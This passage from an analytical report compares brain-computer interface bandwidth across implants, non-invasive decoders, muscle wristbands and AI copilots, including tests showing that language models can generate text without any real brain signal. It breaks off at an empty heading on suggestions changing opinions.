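Paradromics has reported more than 200 bits per second for its implant in tests on sheep, nearly 18 times Neuralink's record. Researchers played the sheep sequences of tones, recorded their brain responses, and measured how much information the recordings contained about which tones had been played.

If the tones came from a set of 32, for example, identifying one would give 5 bits, and identifying 40 a second without error would give 200 bits per second. The researchers chose the tones, so the sheep did not have to choose or want anything. In Jiang's terms, this is decodable neural information but not authorised output.

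The test is still useful to engineers because they know exactly which tones they played, so they can compare two devices without the results depending on a user's skill or motivation. The test also shows that the hardware can transmit at least 200 bits per second from brain tissue. If a person's output levelled off at 10 bits per second with the same hardware, it would probably be limited by something else, such as the decoder, the part of the brain the electrodes were in, or how quickly the person can choose.

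A high rate is less surprising for hearing than for deliberate action. Zheng and Meister's limit applies to behaviour, not to what the senses take in, so the sheep result doesn't contradict it. To contradict the limit, Paradromics would have to show a person selecting or composing messages at much more than 10 bits per second.

### How long implants last

The longest record of durability comes from the BrainGate trials, whose participants have mostly used Utah arrays, small silicon grids of needle-like electrodes. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) analysed 20 arrays in the trials' first 14 participants, covering 2,289 recording sessions over 20 years. On average, 35.6% of an array's electrodes recorded recognisable spikes. That share fell by only 7 percentage points over recording periods of up to 7.3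 years, which was better than researchers had expected from earlier studies in monkeys.

Hahn's team had recordings suitable for measuring movement signals from 14 of the arrays, in nine people. Eleven of these provided useful signals throughout. The team measured the ratio of movement signal to noise for the arrays and for able-bodied people using a mouse, whose ratio was 6.29. The typical array had about a third of that ratio, and the best three reached 71% of it. The study leaves out everyone who enrolled from 2021 onwards, including the man who used the speech system at home.

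The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added about the same amount. If a 96-electrode array had a ratio of 2 and each doubling added 0.3, matching the mouse would take about 14 doublings, or more than a million electrodes. Hahn's team also estimates that the weaker arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes, although it measured the trend only up to 192. These results support Jiang's expectation of diminishing returns and suggest that placing electrodes well could matter more than adding them, since the best and worst arrays in the study had the same number.

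Neuralink's electrodes are on flexible threads, and many of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain after the operation. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15% of his electrodes still worked. His grid scores fell, then recovered after Neuralink changed its decoding software. ElonX reports that his record rose from 4.61 bits per second in March 2024 to 9.51 that July, even though most of his electrodes were out of use.

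For the second participant, Neuralink reduced the brain's movement during surgery and narrowed the gap between the implant and the brain. Phoenix Bioscience Core's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, a repost of a Neuralink announcement, says the company then saw no retraction. However, only 39% of that participant's electrodes were working, according to Popular Science. An implant can evidently be useful even when many of its electrodes don't work, which is another reason not to judge implants by their electrode count.

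In the home-use study, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes after 19 months. Card and colleagues counted any electrode that detected at least two spikes a second while the participant spoke, so their figure isn't comparable with the 35.6% from the 20-year study. The wiring was a bigger practical limitation. Cables ran through his skin to computers on a large cart, and he couldn't use the system outside his home.

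### Sending signals into the brain

Links that write to the brain are at an earlier stage than links that read from it. To create a sense of touch, a device passes small currents through electrodes in the part of the cortex that represents the hand, and the person feels pressure or tingling in a particular finger. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that both reads and writes for one person with complete tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs).

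Even a crude sense of touch can help a person use a robotic arm. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, a paralysed man moved objects with a robotic arm. When sensors in the robotic hand sent touch signals to his cortex, his typical time per attempt fell from about 21 seconds to 10. He could already see the arm, but with touch he knew at once when he had grasped an object.

*Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, says that restoring a sense depends on whether the person can tell the stimuli apart and whether the sensations stay stable. Both are difficult because a current activates many neurons near the electrode at once, whereas a real touch produces a finely timed pattern. If a user could distinguish four strengths of touch on each of five fingers, there would be 20 possible sensations, each carrying 4.3 bits if all were equally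 likely. At two sensations a second, the link would carry under 9 bits per second, even if the user never confused them.

Visual prostheses stimulate the retina or the visual cortex, and their users see spots of light. Neighbouring spots tend to merge into a blob, so 100 electrodes do not generally produce a picture of 100 dots. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine avoided this in 2020 by stimulating electrodes in sequence, as if tracing a letter on the person's palm. Blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. Even if each shape could have been any of 26 letters, that would be less than 7 bits per second, about a third of the rate of ordinary reading.

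For someone who can see and hear, a screen is therefore a much faster way to learn what an AI system is doing than these links are. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another review, says that several fundamental limitations still constrain current devices. Better stimulation may well overcome some of them.

### Regulatory status

In the United States, companies usually run small feasibility studies before a pivotal trial, which is meant to provide the main evidence that a device is safe and effective enough to sell. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Neuralink permission for such a trial, named LINK. Neuralink announced this on 25 November 2026 and calls LINK the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. People with ALS may be eligible.

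Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant, which remains investigational. The announcement did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last. Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people by then, up from 21 in January. It is also testing other uses. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) describes a July video of a participant steering an electric wheelchair and a feasibility study in which participants control a robotic arm.

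Synchron places its electrodes inside a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. In its first American trial, six people used the implant for a year, and it caused no deaths or permanent increases in disability. GoEarlyBirdLab's *Ghost in the Shell to Neuralink* (2026) lists the company among those still testing implants in paralysed patients. If Neuralink's description of LINK is right, Synchron had not started a pivotal trial in the United States before LINK.

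Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes that rests on the surface of the brain. In 2025 the FDA cleared it for up to 30 days of use, which suits hospital monitoring but not years of use at home. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports that Precision has combined recordings from 70 patients into a map of the human nervous system. The company argues that the main obstacle to a whole-brain interface is a shortage of data, not of electrodes. The map uses a little over 180 hours of recordings, or about two and a half hours per patient. Recordings this short could show where useful signals are, but not how well anyone would control a device after months of practice.

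China has gone further towards ordinary medical use. By March 2026 it had approved what Blackwell (2026) calls the world's first commercial invasive brain implant. 金融界's *Neuralink估值突破420亿美元大关* (2026), an investor article, says that public insurance is beginning to cover some implant surgery costs and that BCIs are part of the country's current five-year plan. Regulators judge an implant by whether its benefits to a particular group of patients justify its risks, so the first device on the market may not be the fastest. NEO, a leading Chinese system, has only eight electrodes, placed outside the membrane covering the brain.

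### What the results imply for healthy users

The table lists the implant results alongside rates for people without paralysis. The text rates are calculated at five characters per word and one bit per character, with no deduction for errors. Grid scores and text rates are listed separately because they measure different things.

| Text | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant typing, participant with ALS | 9 | 0.8 |
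| Implant typing, T18 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Keyboard, average volunteer | 51 | 4.3 |
| Implant speech, home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant speech, Neuralink | 75 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

| Grid task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant, BrainGate participant with ALS | 2.9 |
| Mouse, ordinary use (Neuralink's figure) | 8–10 |
| Implant, Neuralink record | 11.3 |
| Mouse, best score at Neuralink | 17.1 |

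The best implants now match or slightly exceed ordinary hand-operated tools, but none comes close to ordinary speech. Every human result is within the range that Zheng and Meister found for people using their own bodies. This is consistent with their theory that thought sets the limit, but doesn't confirm it, because the decoders are imperfect and people could be making choices faster than the decoders can detect.

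Neuralink's record rose 19%, from 9.51 bits per second in July 2024 to 11.32 in October 2026. The first step in Musk's forecast, 100 bits per second, is nearly nine times the current record. The grid task may lower the scores, since users have to find each new square before they can select it. But speech results, which don't have this problem, are even lower.

Healthy people might produce clearer signals and keep going for longer than the volunteers. ALS causes fatigue, and the man in the home-use study gave up voicing his words because it took too much effort. But healthy people might do worse, because their motor cortex also controls their hand movements. A cursor decoder would have to distinguish an intention to move the cursor from an intention to pick up a cup, a problem that barely arises for someone whose hands don't move.

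Participants are also unusual in that they chose to have brain surgery and many practise for hours a day. Companies tend to publicise their best results. A trial with one or two people can prove that a speed is possible, but not what a typical user would achieve, because speeds vary between people. T18, for example, typed more than twice as fast as the other participant in the same study.

Healthy people would not have good reason to volunteer until far larger trials had established that the implants were safe. If a serious complication affected one patient in ten, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing no cases among 30 people. A paralysed person might reasonably accept that uncertainty to speak at 56 words a minute instead of 6, but a healthy person can already dictate to an AI system at 160 words a minute without an operation.

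## Experiments with devices that need no surgery

A sensor outside the head avoids the risks of surgery, but it has to detect brain activity through skin and bone, more than a centimetre from the nearest neurons.

### What gets through the skull

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. The skull conducts electricity poorly, so the brain's currents spread sideways, and each electrode picks up activity from a wide area. An implant can count the spikes of neurons beside its electrodes, whereas EEG detects only large groups of neurons that are active together.

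Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. Bone barely distorts these fields, so MEG gives a sharper picture than EEG, which makes decoding much more accurate. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 volunteers type sentences, and their decoder got 32% of characters wrong from MEG and 67% from EEG. However, the fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy* describes a scanner that costs $2 million, weighs half a ton and needs a magnetically shielded room.

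Other methods track blood, which flows towards active neurons over several seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity precisely, but *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) notes that every word within a window of several seconds affects each image. At 160 words a minute, a five-second window contains about 13 words. Optical sensors shine near-infrared light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen. They have the same delay, and the light scatters so much that it reaches only the outer part of the brain.

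Functional ultrasound detects moving blood from its echoes and shows finer detail, but an adult skull weakens and distorts the sound. In 2024, researchers led by the California Institute of Technology avoided this problem in a patient who already needed skull repair by fitting a plastic window that ultrasound can pass through. From the recordings, they could tell when the patient was playing a connect-the-dots video game. In monkeys, ultrasound through an opening in the skull has distinguished eight planned directions of movement, or at most 3 bits per choice. Both results required an opening in the bone, so neither shows how well ultrasound would work through an intact skull.

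Averaging 100 recordings of the same event makes a weak signal easier to detect by cutting random noise to a tenth. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) describes such averaging as essential for usable speech decoding without surgery. But someone speaking at 160 words a minute who had to say each word 100 times would communicate only 1.6 words a minute.

### Brain2Qwerty v2

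The best results for decoding unrestricted sentences without surgery come from Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used MEG to record nine volunteers for ten hours each while they typed about 22,000 sentences in total. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the volunteers were healthy, and they heard each sentence, paused briefly, then typed it without seeing the text on a screen.

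*Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains the decoder's three stages. A neural network first turns the MEG signal into characters. A second network groups these into words and represents each word as a list of numbers related to its meaning. A language model then uses the characters and these numbers to write a sentence. The first version of Brain2Qwerty required the exact time of each keypress, but the second works from a continuous recording.

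Brain2Qwerty v2 got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best participant. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares this with 8% for other methods that need no surgery. The Decoder reports that 28% of the best participant's sentences were perfect and 47% had at most one wrong word, although Meta's announcement puts the second figure at more than half.

The first stage alone got 45% of words right, so the language model added 16 percentage points. But it also raised the character error rate from 28% to 31%, because it writes a fluent sentence even when the brain signal carries little information. A reader is less likely to notice such an error than a string of garbled letters. When one volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

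Accuracy rose log-linearly with the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data improved it by about the same amount. *Text Without Typing* reports that the first stage got roughly 50% of characters wrong after training on 20 hours of recordings and 25% after 90 hours. The data had doubled a little more than twice, so each doubling cut the error rate by 11 or 12 percentage points. If the trend continued, 180 hours would bring the error rate down to about 13%. The trend has to flatten eventually, since errors can't fall below zero, but it had not flattened by the time the researchers ran out of data.

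Researchers can also get more data by recruiting more people, so no one would have to spend weeks in a scanner. In one comparison, training a single model on data from all the volunteers gave a median word error rate of 47.8%, compared with 66.5% when each volunteer had a separate model.

The volunteers were typing, which limits what the experiment can show about a faster link. Most of the usable signal came from the motor cortex as it sent commands to their fingers, so the decoder was recovering movements that an ordinary keyboard could record almost perfectly. The experiment also couldn't have revealed a stream of thought faster than typing, because the volunteers typed every sentence. If they typed at the average speed of 51 words a minute, the system got about 31 words a minute right, and a reader couldn't tell which words those were without guessing.

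It is also uncertain whether the method would work for people with paralysis. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding speech from MEG, states that there is "no clear path" from typing-based decoding to patients who can't move their fingers. That assessment may be too pessimistic, since T18's motor cortex still produced usable typing commands after paralysis. But he had electrodes inside his brain, and MEG might not pick up attempted movements nearly as well.

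Meta calls the system "capable of real-time" decoding, but The Decoder says it does not yet decode in real time. Portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature may eventually replace the half-ton scanner, and the system performed almost as well with half its sensors. Even so, Jean-Rémi King, who leads the research at Meta, said of the first version that he didn't think there was "a path for products".

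### Feeding the decoder noise

A decoder that includes a language model can write plausible text without using the brain signal. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested for this by training some copies of each model on EEG and others on random numbers, then testing every copy on both. A model that uses the brain signal should score much lower on random numbers than on EEG.

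Replacing EEG with noise hardly changed the scores. One measure, BLEU-1, is roughly the share of words in the output that also appear in the correct text. A model based on the language model BART scored 39.3% on it when trained and tested on EEG, and 39.7% when trained and tested on noise.

Teacher forcing also inflated those scores. In this procedure, the tester gives the model the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. A model given "the cat sat on the" can predict "mat" without any EEG, but a patient's device would not have the correct words to work from. Without teacher forcing, the BART model's score fell to about 14%, again whether the input was EEG or noise. The volunteers had been reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, but the models' output often began with "He was" regardless of the text. For one review, the output was a sentence about someone's election to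 Congress.

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem. They tested eight models on the same data and couldn't distinguish the models' scores on EEG from their scores on noise. They then collected new recordings in which people silently recalled the same sentences on several days. They measured how well each model's output correlated with a numerical representation of the right sentence, rather than having it generate text. The best model reached a correlation of 0.17 with EEG and 0.07 with noise. This suggests that EEG contains some information about the sentences, but the result is a long way from readable text.

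Even without a language model, a decoder can also guess words from clues other than brain activity. D'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained a network on data from 723 people who were reading or listening. The network received three seconds of signal starting at each word, and processed all the words in a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that these stretches overlap. By matching the shared part of two neighbouring stretches, the network can infer how far apart the words began, and so roughly how long each word lasted. Duration helps identify a word because, for example, "the" is usually much shorter than "particularly".

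To find out how much this mattered, they gave the network an artificial signal that contained no brain activity but had the same overlaps. The network identified 22.0% of words correctly from this signal, compared with 22.3% from real MEG. When it had to decode each MEG stretch separately, accuracy fell to 9.5%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing among the 50 words in the test.

Some systems do perform better on real recordings than on noise. Jayalath and Parker Jones built a decoder that handles words one at a time, averages five recordings of each word and then applies a language model. Its word error rate was 36.6% with real recordings and 97.1% with noise, while the language model alone had an error rate of 73.8%. However, the participant was listening to speech, and the decoder was given the start time of each word and chose from only 92 words.

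The first Brain2Qwerty also passes. In a test that gave each character equal weight, Jayalath and Parker Jones found that it identified 34.9% of characters from MEG but only 6.8% from artificial signals. They didn't test the second version, but it doesn't need the timing of keystrokes, so it can't use the same shortcut. Its first stage also gets 45% of words right without the language model, which noise probably couldn't produce.

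### Words a person only thinks

A link that captured thoughts before they became movements would have to decode something other than typing or hearing, and the obvious candidate is inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Csaky and colleagues to distinguish five words. When the participant read the words silently, decoders were right 30 to 40% of the time, against 20% by chance. That is 0.04 to 0.15 bits per word by Wolpaw and colleagues' formula. When the participant only imagined the words, the results were essentially at chance.

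Part of the difficulty is getting training data. To learn to decode inner speech, a network needs recordings labelled with what the person was thinking at each moment. Asking people afterwards doesn't give the exact timing, and telling them what to think and when mixes the brain's response to the instruction into the recording. Marquardt and colleagues observe that collecting ideal labels would require the mind-reading device that researchers are trying to build.

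They used silent reading as a substitute and recorded one person reading about 240,000 words over 49 hours, with 19 dry electrodes on the scalp. Their decoder identified words better than chance, including some rare ones, and it kept improving as they added data. But the brain also responds strongly to the shapes of letters during reading, and removing electrodes near the visual areas cut the decoder's advantage on individual words by about a third. More data may well improve EEG decoding, but progress on words that people see doesn't guarantee progress on words they come up with themselves.

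In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) found that the best balance for decoding imagined speech relied more on the language model and less on the brain signal than the best balance for heard speech.

*A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) compares decoders by how much of the information in the words of everyday English they can convey. If someone wants to use 1,000 equally likely words, a decoder that recognises 50 of them perfectly conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that covers all 1,000 and is right half the time conveys 3.98. On this measure, the systems that need no surgery conveyed between 0.3% and 3.6% of the available information, and the best implant conveyed 93.7%. The comparison doesn't include Brain2Qwerty.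 In the tests without surgery, people listened to or watched material that someone else had chosen, so what the decoders recovered was not authorised output.

### Muscle-signal wristbands

A device can also avoid surgery by detecting a movement command after it has left the brain. When someone moves a finger, nerves from the spinal cord activate muscles in the forearm, and the muscles produce electrical signals strong enough to detect through the skin. Detecting these signals this way is called surface electromyography. Meta (2025) stresses in a white paper that its wristband doesn't sense signals from the brain and sends no information back to the body. The wristband isn't a BCI in the sense used here, because it relies on muscles.

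The main difficulty is that people's arms differ and the wristband sits slightly differently each time. Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* by collecting data from thousands of people (more than 6,500, according to heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface*). They then tested the wristband on new users without calibrating it for each one.

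The typical new user reached 0.66 targets a second when steering and made 0.88 recognised gestures a second. Writing by moving the hand as if holding a pen gave 20.9 words a minute. Nature Asia compares this with about 36 words a minute on a phone keyboard. Adapting the handwriting decoder to an individual improved its performance by 16%.

The people who reached these speeds could see the results as they worked, so the speeds are better evidence of a usable device than Brain2Qwerty's accuracy on recordings. The wristband also works for people whose data was not used to train it, whereas implants need calibration for each user.

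*LowKeyEMG* (2025) reaches a similar speed, 23.3 words a minute, with only seven hand gestures. Four of them stand for groups of letters, and a language model infers which letters the user meant. *Myovox* (2026) uses signals from muscles in the face to produce text, and reports a word error rate of 40.6% for one healthy person's speech. That is close to Brain2Qwerty v2's 39%, and *Myovox* doesn't need a shielded room.

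### Compared with a keyboard and microphone

The table converts these speeds into bits per second as before. Brain2Qwerty's entry counts only correct words and assumes an average typing speed, so it is a rough upper estimate.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband, handwriting | 20.9 | 1.7 |
| LowKeyEMG, seven gestures | 23.3 | 1.9 |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, correct words | 31 | 2.6 |
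| Phone keyboard | 36 | 3.0 |
| Computer keyboard, average volunteer | 51 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

For giving an AI system long instructions, an able-bodied person is therefore better off with a keyboard, or better still a microphone. More data could make Brain2Qwerty much more accurate, but if its users still had to type, even a perfect version would only match the keyboard. To beat speech, a decoder would have to detect words that people had chosen but not yet typed or said, and the experiments on inner speech are far from achieving that.

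The wristband is more useful for short commands. Someone who is walking, or in a meeting where talking would be rude, could approve an AI agent's next step or stop the agent with a small finger movement. At 0.88 gestures a second, that takes a little over a second, which may be quicker than getting a phone out of a pocket.

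## Experiments with AI that completes the user's signal

When a user's signal is too weak or too slow, an AI system can fill in what is missing. A phone keyboard does this when it suggests the next word. A BCI depends on this help far more than a keyboard does, and its user may have no quick way besides the BCI to object when the AI gets something wrong.

### Weighing the signal against the prior

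A decoder with a language model usually chooses its text by Bayes' rule:

P(text | signal) ∝ P(signal | text) × P(text)

P(signal | text) is how probable the recorded brain activity would be if the user were trying to say that text. P(text) is the language prior, which doesn't depend on the brain activity. The decoder multiplies the two for every candidate text and scales the results to add up to 100%.

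Suppose a patient tries to say "I do not want treatment". The signal favours that sentence over "I do want treatment" by 4 to 1, but the language prior favours the second sentence by 10 to 1. Multiplying the two weights for each sentence gives 4 for the first and 10 for the second, so the decoder outputs "I do want treatment" with a confidence of 10/14, or 71%.

The decoder's calculation is correct. If patients really say they want treatment ten times as often as they refuse it, "I do want treatment" will be right in 10 out of 14 such cases. But the prior describes people in general, and this patient is an exception.

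Suppose every recording favours one of the two sentences by 4 to 1, and the favoured sentence is the right one 80% of the time. Without a prior, the device is right for 80% of patients, whether or not they want treatment. With the prior, it says "I do want treatment" every time, because the prior's 10 to 1 odds for that sentence always outweigh the recording's 4 to 1. Overall accuracy rises to 91%, but the share of refusals that get through falls from 80% to zero, and patients have no control over the answer.

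Repeating the sentence can help. If two independent attempts each favour the refusal by 4 to 1, together they favour it by 16 to 1, which makes the right sentence 62% likely. A third attempt raises this to 86%. However, the software has to identify these as attempts at the same sentence, and repetition would not correct for a fault that affects every attempt, such as a shifted electrode.

Engineers can also give the prior less weight. If they take its square root, 10 to 1 becomes about 3.2 to 1, and the decoder outputs the refusal with 56% confidence. But the decoder then makes more mistakes in ordinary sentences, where the prior is usually right.

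### Separating the user's bits from the model's

Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the two contributions can be compared in bits. The signal supplied log₂ 4 = 2 bits in favour of the refusal, and the prior supplied log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits against it.

For any text that a device outputs, the signal's contribution is

log₂ [P(text | signal) / P(text)],

which measures how much more probable the text became once the decoder had the signal. The prior alone made "I do want treatment" 91% likely, and the signal lowered this to 71%. Its contribution was therefore −0.35 bits, and the device spoke a sentence that the patient's brain activity had counted against. Software could calculate this number for every sentence and flag the negative ones.

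The same calculation shows how AI raises apparent speed. Suppose a carer asks "Are you thirsty?" and the user's device replies "Yes, could I have some water please". The reply has 35 characters, so it counts as 35 bits at Shannon's rate of one bit per character. But a language model given the question might assign this reply a probability of 1 in 16. If the user's signal then raises that probability to 1, it has contributed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the exchange takes five seconds, the device appears to run at 7 bits per second while the user supplies 0.8. The model's help is still useful to the user, but the higher rate isn't evidence of a fast link to the brain.

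These figures depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, so experiments are more convincing. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), Aarthy Nagarajan, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, proposes holding the decoded brain activity constant and varying only the assistance. One version would use the decoder alone, another would complete the user's text, and a third would complete it while accounting for uncertainty. Any difference in the results must then come from the assistance. Feeding a decoder noise, as Jo and colleagues did, complements this design by measuring what the model can produce without a user.

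Researchers should also ask users to say improbable things. In the treatment example, a device that used no signal from the brain would score 91% on a typical group of patients, and researchers could detect the problem only from the patients who refused.

Separating the user's contribution from the machine's is harder with robots, because the robot balances, grips and avoids collisions while the user does something quite different. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* assigns percentages of control to the robot and the BCI, but describes them as conceptual, not as experimental constants. An experimenter can get a firmer number by choosing the goal at random, telling only the user, and counting how often the robot reaches it.

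### A copilot for a cursor and a robotic arm

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of AI assistance in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, using EEG with three healthy participants and one man paralysed from the waist down. He attempted to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and the decoder turned these into left, right, up and down.

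People who steer a cursor to the left also look to the left, and scalp electrodes pick up eye movements. To keep the decoder from relying on these movements, the researchers trained it on a task in which an instruction such as "left leg" appeared at a random place on the screen, so participants' gaze did not indicate which leg they were trying to move.

In the main cursor task, participants had to move the cursor to one of eight targets around a circle, hold it there for half a second, then return it to the centre. The copilot was given the positions of the eight targets and the centre in advance, but not which was the current target. It used the cursor's path and the decoded velocity to estimate how likely each position was to be the target, and pulled the cursor towards the likelier ones. It had learned to do this in a simulation that rewarded it for moving towards the right target.

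With the copilot, healthy participants reached 2.3 times as many targets per minute, and the paralysed man reached 4.3 times as many. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports 2.1 and 3.9 from the published version of the study. The copilot had to infer each target from the user's own signals, so users were in fact communicating their choices faster.

Most of the gain came at the end of each movement. Participants did not touch the target significantly sooner, but the median time they then took to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. They could already show which target they wanted, but mainly lacked the steadiness to stay on it.

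The copilot could help this much because there were only nine places to go. If someone wanted to reach a spot between two targets, it would pull the user towards one of them. Lee and colleagues note that for a task with no set goals, such as free drawing, their system would revert to an ordinary BCI.

The arm's copilot did a simpler task. A camera located four coloured blocks and four crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm, which automatically picked up a block when within an inch (2.54 centimetres) of it and put it down when equally close to a cross. Without the copilot, the participant had to hold the arm still over the right spot to pick up or put down a block. The supplement to the published study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), shows how many attempts to move one particular block to one particular cross succeeded.

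| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

There were 16 combinations of block and cross, so random choices would have succeeded about twice in 32 attempts. The paralysed man succeeded ten times, which shows that he was directing the arm, though not reliably.

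He did much better at a longer task, in which he had to move all four blocks to their crosses in a set order. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that this took him about six and a half minutes and that he couldn't do it without the AI. The review describes his success rate as 93%, which isn't directly comparable to his 10 out of 32 in the single-block task. Attempts at that task ended as soon as he put a block down anywhere, whereas in the longer task he could pick a misplaced block up again. The 93% is the share of blocks that were on the right cross at the end. Being able to correct mistakes seems to have made up for a lot of poor steering.

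A copilot can also hinder the user. In some of his early attempts, the arm would pick up only the block that scored highest on a formula combining its distance with the direction he was steering. Twice the arm reached the correct cross but failed to put the block down, and once it passed over the correct block and took a wrong one. The researchers stopped using the formula in his later attempts.

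The four participants were not typical. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paraplegia for a day each, then stopped because their attempted leg movements didn't produce clear enough EEG signals. A copilot needs a usable signal to complete, though other movements might have produced one in these two people.

### Three levels of autonomy

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared different amounts of AI help. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each person controlled a robot, and each pair had ten minutes to serve both members the right meal and drink.

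With "assisted teleoperation", participants drove the robot by looking at direction commands on the screen. They selected an object by looking at it for up to three seconds, then chose between two actions by imagining a left or right movement, which an EEG decoder interpreted. With "shared autonomy", they looked at a landmark such as the cupboard and the robot drove there by itself, but they still selected the objects and actions. With "full automation", they used EEG to choose a meal and a drink from pictures, and the robot did the rest.

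| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time to finish (seconds) | 483 | 425 | 151 |
| Average time to give a command successfully (seconds) | 250 | 143 | 17 |

Full automation was nearly three times as fast as shared autonomy. The difference in success was not statistically significant and may have been due more to the eye tracker than to the level of autonomy, since participants selected objects with their gaze under shared autonomy but had to rely on EEG under full automation.

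The EEG decoder was right only 59% of the time in offline tests with two options, which is 0.02 bits per choice by Wolpaw and colleagues' formula. But participants could also veto a choice by clenching their jaw, and the robot would then carry out the other option. A second decoder recognised clenches from muscle activity with 96% accuracy, so someone who vetoed every mistake would convey about 0.76 bits per choice however badly the EEG decoder performed.

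The results suggest that much of the pairs' success depended on the jaw. Under full automation, each pair made four choices. If each choice had been right 59% of the time, all four would have been right in 12% of sessions, yet 67% of the pairs succeeded. The live decoder waited for three identical readings in a row, which probably improved its accuracy but is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

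Participants generally preferred full automation, although they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. They risked little, since the worst outcome was a simulated plate of the wrong food. Full automation also limited them to meals the researchers had set up beforehand. By contrast, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier research in which users wanted more control even though highly autonomous systems outperformed direct brain control.

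Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) built a system with a similar division of labour, described in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*. Eighteen healthy participants chose an object with their eyes and used imagined movement to select an action such as "Place" or "Use". They worked through everyday tasks such as operating an oven, and rated the system's usability as good. In both systems, users pick from many objects with their eyes and use the brain signal only to pick from a few actions, which makes sense because the signal is so weak.

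### Predictive cursors and assistants on call

Neuralink's jumping cursor uses prediction with an implant, where the signal is much stronger. Łysoń sees the jump as a step from imitating a hand and mouse towards designing an interface for the brain.

Antipov says the system identifies the user's target from brain activity. If it uses nothing else, the choice is still entirely the user's. But a developer could easily have it also factor in what people usually do next, such as pressing "Send" after writing a message. The cursor would then seem faster in daily use, but it would more often jump to "Send" when the user wanted "Delete". The grid task wouldn't reveal either effect, because each new square is random and can't be predicted from habit.

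A jump also removes some feedback. Someone steering an ordinary cursor can see it drifting towards the wrong button and correct it, but when the cursor jumps, they see the mistake only after it lands. This does little harm if the user still has to click, because they can check the cursor's position first. If the software also clicked, the user would notice the error only after, say, a message had been sent.

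Neuralink has also developed a prototype trigger that lets an implant user call up Grok, the AI assistant made by Musk's company xAI. The trigger needs very little information from the brain because it only has to detect reliably when the user wants the assistant, whose response can be any length. A 300-word letter has about 1,500 characters and so counts as roughly 1,500 bits. If the user only triggered the assistant and let it infer the rest from earlier messages, their brain would supply about one bit. To authorise the letter as their own, they would have to read it, which takes about 77 seconds at an ordinary reading speed.

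### When suggestions change opinions

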